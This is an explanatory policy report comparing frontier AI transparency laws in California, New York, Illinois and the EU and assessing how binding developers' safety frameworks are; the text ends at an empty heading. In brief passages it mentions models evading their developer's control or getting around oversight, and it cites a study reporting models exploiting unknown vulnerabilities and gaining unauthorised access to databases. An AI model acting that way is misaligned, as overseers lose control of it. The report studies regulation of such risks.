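# How strongly transparency and disclosure duties constrain frontier AI developers

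## What are transparency duties, and why did legislators choose them?

A transparency duty legally requires a company to publish information or report it to a public body, but leaves the company free to build and release its product without permission. Since January 2026, such duties have applied to the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. California was the first US state to act, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act. The details differ, but all three state laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

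Governments have stricter options than transparency duties. Licensing bars a developer from training or releasing a model until a regulator approves it. Mandatory testing requires the developer to run tests chosen by the state, and usually to hold back a model that fails them. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs. Under a pure transparency duty, a company could report that its new model is dangerous and still release it. SB 53 goes somewhat further, because it also requires the largest developers to follow the safety rules they have written for themselves.

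### Which models and developers the laws cover

The key definitions come from SB 53, as archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the status begins before the model exists. A large frontier developer is one whose whole corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

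Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Others must report incidents and publish a short notice for each model, giving details such as its release date and the languages it supports. Sorting developers by revenue can produce odd results, such as placing a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little in the lower tier and a small laboratory inside a conglomerate in the upper one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York first sorted developers by computing power, then switched to California's revenue threshold. Illinois also uses $500 million, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

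Neither threshold measures danger, and the expert study that shaped SB 53 criticized both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute predicts risk poorly because it ignores how people distribute and use a model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. It suggested that compute might work best as a simple first filter. It also warned against sorting developers by size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a very influential model. The report noted that the European Union sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets the regulator add models on other grounds, such as having 10,000 registered business users.

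The California legislature used compute and revenue anyway, apparently because developers can tell in advance whether they meet those thresholds. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts and knows last year's revenue, but it has no test results until the model exists. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. The department must consider how early and how easily a company can know whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outside verification matters because each developer makes the initial judgment itself. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether they were covered. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which a missing disclosure may mean either that a company is exempt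 or that it broke the rule.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 concerns a narrow band of harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

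- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Bias, deepfakes and job losses fall outside the definition, however widespread, and so do a thousand separate million-dollar frauds, because they are not one incident.

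The words about human oversight narrow it further. On a plain reading, a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid falls outside the second kind of conduct, because a human supervised the model. California's earlier failed bill, SB 1047, would have covered that case. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model could cause a critical harm by "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

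The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed SB 53, defended the definition by pointing to marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what older tools already make possible. It wrote that a search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can pull that material together and guide the person through manufacture. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York adopted the identical definition. In doing so, New York's legislators dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct, which made the test easier to meet.

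### From voluntary promises to a veto

Developers began publishing safety rules before any of these laws required it. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that stressed public transparency, with more detail for trusted parties such as a developer's home government. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe levels of dangerous capability and the precautions to take when a model reaches them.

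Developers' disclosure remained uneven. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they made public, and Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. The legislature drew on this kind of record when it passed SB 53. In its findings, it credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

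California's first attempt at binding rules went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of one. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, under regulations approved by a new Board of Frontier Models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or at least $10 million at the bill's threshold. The bill did not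 create a licensing system, since no official had to approve a release, but a court could have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, and full disclosure would not have been a defence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's rules also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted any rule to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

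Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about size. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it too covers only the largest models. It differs mainly in what it requires of the companies it covers.

### The evidence problem

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier AI. The resulting California Report of June 2025 took no position on any bill. It started from a problem that an international panel of AI experts had called the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if the technology advances suddenly.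 To address this, the report proposed beginning with rules that produce evidence.

Legislators made disclosure compulsory because developers hold most of that evidence. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how its safeguards performed in testing, and how well it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Without a legal duty to disclose, a government knows only what the developer chooses to share and what outsiders can learn from the released product. For example, the California Report's passage on growing biological and cyber risks relies heavily on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose to publish. One was Anthropic's statement that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them.

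Bommasani and colleagues supported the point with two histories. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The group did not accuse AI developers of similar motives, and some commenters on its draft replied that AI companies already publish far more than cigarette makers ever did. The tobacco case is also an awkward argument for a disclosure law, because secrecy was only part of the problem. Independent scientists had strong evidence on lung cancer by the 1950s, but the first federal regulation, a one-line warning on the packet, came in 1966. The group also concluded that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

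The approach is therefore "trust but verify". The state lets developers design their own risk management, since they have the expertise, and then uses outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports to test their claims. The group expected the cost to be low, because companies already produce much of the information for internal use. It also predicted a "race to the top", in which companies with weak practices would stand out and attract scrutiny. That prediction depends on verification, because comparing disclosures does little to expose a company that describes weak practices in strong language. Disclosure also can't reveal more than the developer knows, which may not be enough for a technology this new.

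### What survived in the statutes

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. To address opponents' concerns, its backers had dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of models used internally out of public view.

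The evidence argument is a good reason to start with disclosure, but not to drop audits, which also produce evidence. Political resistance better explains why legislators dropped them. New York followed a similar path. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators later repealed that article and replaced it with one centered on transparency and reporting. Its stated purpose, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is "to create more transparency", a phrase that also appears in California's findings.

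Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of large developers from 2028, under an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three statutes together as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

Some of the missing evidence is now available. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study describes the law as a first step that should inform later policy. Its findings suggest that as the evidence improves, the evidence dilemma becomes a weaker reason to stop at a law that mainly collects more of it.

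### Three ways a duty can constrain a developer

A transparency duty constrains a company only to the extent that the company acts differently than it would have without the duty. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a published framework is weak evidence that a duty constrained them.

A transparency duty can change what a developer does. Because it will have to account for its decisions, the company may run a test it would have skipped, delay a release, or tighten security around its weights. A duty can also make the developer disclose information it would have kept private, either to the public or only to a state office. Or it can expose the developer to a penalty. The Attorney General can then sue the developer for breaking what used to be only a promise in its safety framework.

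Any of these can happen without the others. A company that has always published thorough reports may change nothing and reveal nothing new when the law takes effect, but it now risks a fine if it misstates its compliance. Officials can learn something important from a confidential summary sent to a state office while the developer carries on as before. Changes in conduct are the hardest to establish from outside, because a delayed release looks the same whether the cause was the law, the company's own caution or an engineering problem.

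## What do the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois later copied most of its wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as one core template with local additions. California's text therefore determines most of what an American developer has to publish. For each duty, the legislature set some requirements and left other decisions to the company, which limits how much the duty can change companies' behaviour.

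### California's framework duty

The Act, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. It defines a framework as written technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A company therefore breaks the law if it publishes a framework but ignores it, or follows one but keeps it private.

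The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices, into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
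5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance that makes sure the company follows these processes;
10. managing the risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

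The law requires a framework to cover every topic on this list. It also requires the developer to publish the framework on a public website, where anyone can read it. It leaves nearly everything else to the developer.

The second topic is thresholds, the points at which a developer treats a model as dangerous enough to need extra precautions. SB 53 requires thresholds but doesn't specify their values or a test. One company could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that guides a novice through making a known pathogen. Another could wait for a model that helps an expert design a new one, and so introduce its strictest safeguards much later. Both would have covered the topic. The third topic leaves similar room, since the developer must explain how it applies safeguards but chooses the safeguards itself.

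The fourth topic comes closest to a rule about releases. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model, but it does not have to name any result that would stop the release. If a framework requires only that senior managers consider the assessments before each launch, managers who read alarming results and launched anyway would have followed it.

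The text requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it is unclear whether the company could simply write that it uses none. A separate provision requires it to report, for each model, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which suggests the extent can be zero.

A document with no method for reducing risk would probably fail SB 53's definition of a framework, and a company must follow the framework it writes. But no provision limits how much risk may remain after the company has followed its own rules, whereas SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have set such a limit. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is a statement in the legislature's findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted and do not themselves impose duties, and the phrase does not appear in the sections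 that do. The findings also call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act supplies no template or common scale for comparing developers' thresholds.

This restraint is defensible because researchers do not agree on how to measure many of these capabilities, and a number written into a statute in 2025 might have been out of date within a year. But two developers can both comply while accepting very different levels of risk, and officials have no ground under the Act to object to the laxer one.

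### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, and it does not have to publish the review or announce that it took place.

The duty is firmer when a developer changes its framework. Within 30 days of making a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification. Because the deadline runs from the change, the public can learn of it after it has taken effect. As written, the Act could let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule a week later, and publish its explanation weeks after that. A court might close that gap by holding the company to the published version until the new one appears, but the Act does not say so.

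The Act also sets no test for a good justification, and no official has to approve it. A company could simply write that its competitors had released similar models without mishap. Even a weak published reason is useful, because researchers and journalists can compare the new version with the old one, and the company's own staff can compare the stated reason with what they heard in meetings. Changes that are not "material" need no notice, and the Act does not define the term, so the developer initially decides which changes qualify.

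### The transparency report

The framework describes a company's general method, while the transparency report covers one model. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so outside testers can work on it before the report is published. Internal use does not count either, however extensive. The state receives information about the risks of internal use through a separate, confidential channel.

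Every frontier developer, large or small, has to include seven items:

- its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

An ordinary product page would carry most of this anyway, and none of it helps a reader judge whether the model is dangerous.

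Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. They can put all of this in a system card, the document many developers already use to describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

The results are the most valuable part because SB 53 can force a company to disclose findings it would rather keep private. A company that assesses a model under its framework and gets a worrying result must summarise that result by launch day. Before 2026, it could have left the result out.

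How much a developer must disclose depends on its framework, though. The duty covers only assessments conducted under that framework, so a company whose framework requires few tests will have little to summarise. An alarming experiment that a research team ran on its own initiative may fall outside the duty. A summary can be a paragraph or a hundred pages long. The Act does not require the developer to explain its test methods, give raw scores or compare the model with its predecessor. It encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but these are expressly optional.

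The developer also has a say in when it must report. SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model. Instead, under the sixth framework topic, the company describes how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a report. Developers often improve a model through a series of updates, so a company that defines minor changes broadly could go a long time between reports. A company that ignored its published rule would violate its own framework.

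### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their framework. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, and on its plain wording it also covers a blog post, an interview with the chief executive or testimony to a legislative committee.

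This duty gives the developer less discretion than the others because a company cannot define for itself what counts as false. There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It should protect a developer that tests a model competently, announces that the model gives no useful help with nerve agents, and learns a month later that users have found a way around the safeguards. A developer that sincerely made the same statement but never ran a relevant test would have trouble showing that it was reasonable.

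SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the framework or the report, which weakens its ban on false statements. An investigator can check a claim like "we ran 400 trials with outside biologists" much more easily than one like "we apply robust safeguards", so a cautious lawyer may well advise a developer to write less and in vaguer terms. An investigator would also need evidence from inside the company to show that a statement was false, which is why audits and whistleblowers matter so much to enforcing the ban.

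Developers may redact the documents they publish under the Act where this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of what they removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The legislature limited the reasons companies can give for redacting and required them to say when they have done so. The developer decides what to redact, no official reviews the decision in advance, and the Act does not require the company to send the state an unredacted version. Protecting trade secrets is probably the broadest permitted reason, since a company could plausibly claim that both its test methods and the workings of its safeguards are commercially valuable. But developers may rarely need to use it, because the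 framework is a description and the report consists of summaries, and a company can leave details out of either without marking a gap.

### New York adds a regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

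New York's amended act closely follows California's SB 53. The ten topics, the yearly review, the 30-day rule, the contents of the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the grounds for redaction are all the same in substance. One difference in the framework duty could matter: California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. "Handles" points more towards actual practice, since a company can have an approach to something it has barely begun to do. The state could also cite "in detail" against a framework made of generalities. Neither phrase sets a minimum level of safety, so a detailed account of weak precautions would still comply, though readers could more easily see the weakness.

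The act's bigger addition is a permanent office to carry out the law, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers fund the office in proportionate shares. The state's Attorney General can sue over most violations, while the office handles those that concern filings made to it.

The office may also adopt regulations to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and a duty to send safety frameworks to the office. California's act expressly allows its Office of Emergency Services to make rules only about which federal incident-reporting regimes can replace the state's own. California would generally have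 to pass another law to require more from developers.

New York's rulemaking power has its own limits. The examples in the act all concern information, and any further requirements must serve the "underlying purpose" of the act, whose stated purpose is transparency. A rule requiring clearer descriptions of thresholds would easily fit within that power, but a rule setting the thresholds would invite a lawsuit. Developers would have a strong case, because the legislature had just repealed the act's own limit on risky releases.

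From January 2027, New York will also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, three contact people and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A company with a publicly traded parent must list only holders of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the information changes materially.

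New York's rule that no developer may operate without a filing works more like registration than a licence, because the act gives the office no power to reject a developer whose model is dangerous or whose framework is poor. The filing does help with the null compliance that followed New York's earlier rule on AI. The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so anyone can ask why an obvious candidate is missing. California has no such list.

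The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, a condition that nearly all widely available models meet. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium.

### Illinois staggers its dates

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. Some obligations take effect a year after the act does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

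Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement much like New York's from 1 January 2027 and must renew it every year. The duty to write, follow and publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The yearly audit requirement starts on the same date, but a company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days from that point. The transparency report, the ban on false statements and the incident reports have no start date of their own, so they begin when the act takes effect in January 2027.

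Throughout 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise the assessments they conducted under their frameworks, but does not yet require them to have a framework. This should cause little trouble in practice, since California already requires one and New York will from January 2027. The staggered start dates mostly delay when Illinois can act against a company for breaking its own framework.

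Illinois returned to California's weaker wording, so a developer's framework need only describe how it "approaches" each topic. The act adds one small requirement to the transparency report, that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make it much easier to compare many reports at once, but it will do little for verification, because a reader needs the underlying test data, rather than a summary, to check a claim. The act does not define the format, so the benefit will depend on whether developers settle on a common one.

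### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's rules differ more. The AI Act imposes duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the dangers specific to the most capable models. It presumes such risk in any model above its threshold of 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's higher threshold matches that of a Biden-era executive order that has since been rescinded.

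The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while others have to prove it by other means (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had not signed by late July 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), but the Act still binds it.

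*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's full text and includes a statement from the experts who led the work on the Safety and Security chapter, including Zacherl. They wrote the chapter assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to revise it or find another way to limit the duties to the frontier.

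The chapter requires each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. Several of its contents resemble those required by SB 53, but the Code adds conditions on what the signatory may write. For each systemic risk, the company must normally define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. The company must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, a forecast that none of the three state laws requires.

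Signatories to the Code also promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment before going any further.

This is the clearest difference from SB 53, which has no such rule. The European rule is weaker than it sounds, because the company decides what "acceptable" means. The Code sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum probability of disaster. But the company must commit to a measurable threshold in advance and defend it to a regulator, which makes it harder to quietly change the threshold once a model is ready for release.

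### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories report mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must finalise their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The Office should also have a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version straight away.

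The Model Report goes far deeper than California's transparency report. Among other things, it must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
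- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months.

Even a few random samples let an official see what the model actually produced instead of relying on the company's description, and the Office can request more. The company may redact the report only where national security laws require it. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

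The public gets much less. Signatories commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". A separate transparency chapter commits every signatory to keeping technical documentation for its models. The AI Office receives this documentation only on request, and companies that build products on the models receive only the parts meant for them. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

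California does roughly the reverse. The public can read the framework, subject to redactions, and officials see little more than the public does, apart from incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. The state laws therefore depend heavily on outside readers, such as researchers, reporters and rival companies, who cannot compel answers to follow-up questions. The European system depends on a small group of officials who can ask almost anything, if they have time to read what they receive.

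### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. The grace period ended on 2 August 2026 for new models. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

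The EU AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluations, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can impose fines. The California, New York and Illinois laws give no state regulator comparable power over a model's release. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, does not directly affect the Office's or the Commission's powers.

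The EU's AI Office plans to use its formal powers only when talks with providers are not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues, which are regular talks with each provider about how it assesses and reduces risk, as the first tool of choice, and states that in this respect "nothing changes in August". This approach may suit a field in which both sides are still learning how to test models. But much of what the EU regime achieves will happen in private, where outsiders cannot easily tell whether the talks are productive or too lenient.

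Staffing is the other constraint. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. A year earlier, the experts who drafted the safety chapter had urged it to expand the safety unit to 100 people. That gap looks serious because the regime relies so much on officials closely reading long technical reports.

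### The four regimes side by side

A company that operates in all four places can have a separate policy for each or a single policy that meets the strictest rule on every point. The single policy would have to be as detailed as New York requires, be published in full as California requires, and include a release rule that meets the European Code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
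|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for groups with over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same thresholds as California | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
| **Framework** | Public; describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Public; describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics | Public; California's wording | Unredacted to the AI Office, public summary "as necessary"; must include criteria for acceptable risk |
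| **Model report** | Public, by the time of deployment; summaries of assessments and results | Same as California | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries | Full report to the AI Office by market launch, public summary "as necessary" |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
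| **Regulator** | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
| **Effective date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026, or 2027 for older models |

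## How far does a safety framework bind the company that wrote it?

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for a framework, so the strength of the duty to follow one depends on how the company drafts it. A company can write a framework that it will hardly ever break. Two close studies of the published frameworks, and the developers' own explanations of their revisions, now provide a fair amount of evidence on whether companies have done this.

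### Two promises and one risky release

Two hypothetical developers have published safety frameworks. The first promises to apply mitigations "as appropriate" where testing indicates a heightened biological risk. The second promises not to release any model that correctly answers more than 60% of the questions in a named virology test until a filter stops at least 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests. Each company now has a model that scores 70% on that test, adds a filter that stops 80% of those requests, and releases the model.

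The Attorney General can prove that the second developer broke its framework without arguing about how dangerous the release was. The test score, the filter's result and the release date are enough. The first developer took the same risk, but it can answer that its managers considered an 80% filter appropriate. To win, the state would have to show that nobody at the company made any such judgement, or that the managers decided they needed a better filter and released the model without one. That would take internal emails or a witness. A judge could perhaps read "appropriate" as what a competent expert would consider appropriate, but SB 53 doesn't specify this, and the company would reply that it promised to use its own judgement and did.

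The developer could get around the second promise too. It could test the model half-heartedly, so that it scores 55%, or raise the limit to 75% shortly before the release, as the 30-day rule seems to allow. A precise rule can also be lax, since a limit of 99% on the virology test would be just as easy to enforce and would stop almost nothing.

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and reviewed its own compliance a year later. It reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the policy's three-month interval ran out. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that teams would otherwise rush the work. In 2024, the only consequence of the overrun was a slightly embarrassing disclosure. Today, the same overrun would be a violation under a framework that SB 53 covers, but extending the interval would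 still be lawful.

### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve developers had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into 65 weighted criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores.

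Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision published by any of the twelve for each criterion would score 54%.

The 54% is more informative than the ranking because a developer can't call a promise impossible when a competitor has already made it, though it can fairly object to a young industry being held to the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in even this comparison. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities, and such a company may find ambitious promises easier to make because it is less likely to have to keep them.

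The findings on wording matter most for enforcement. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify, and they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development. Several made their precautions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

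The companies were much clearer about who decides. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for their procedures for approving development and release. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A state could therefore prove fairly easily that a company had skipped a review its framework required, but would struggle to prove that a company had accepted too much risk after holding the review.

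Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies weakened their commitments during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In the September 2025 version, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an investigator would have to find out which body that meant before asking whether it had met.

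The study scores only documents, so a company with strong safety habits and a terse framework would score badly. Companies can also fall short of their frameworks. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The criteria reward having a process but can't detect a badly designed one, so a company could score well with thresholds that it had set far too high. The scores also involve judgement, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. These limits don't much weaken the finding about wording, because anyone can read the quoted phrases.

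### Changes that the changelogs leave out

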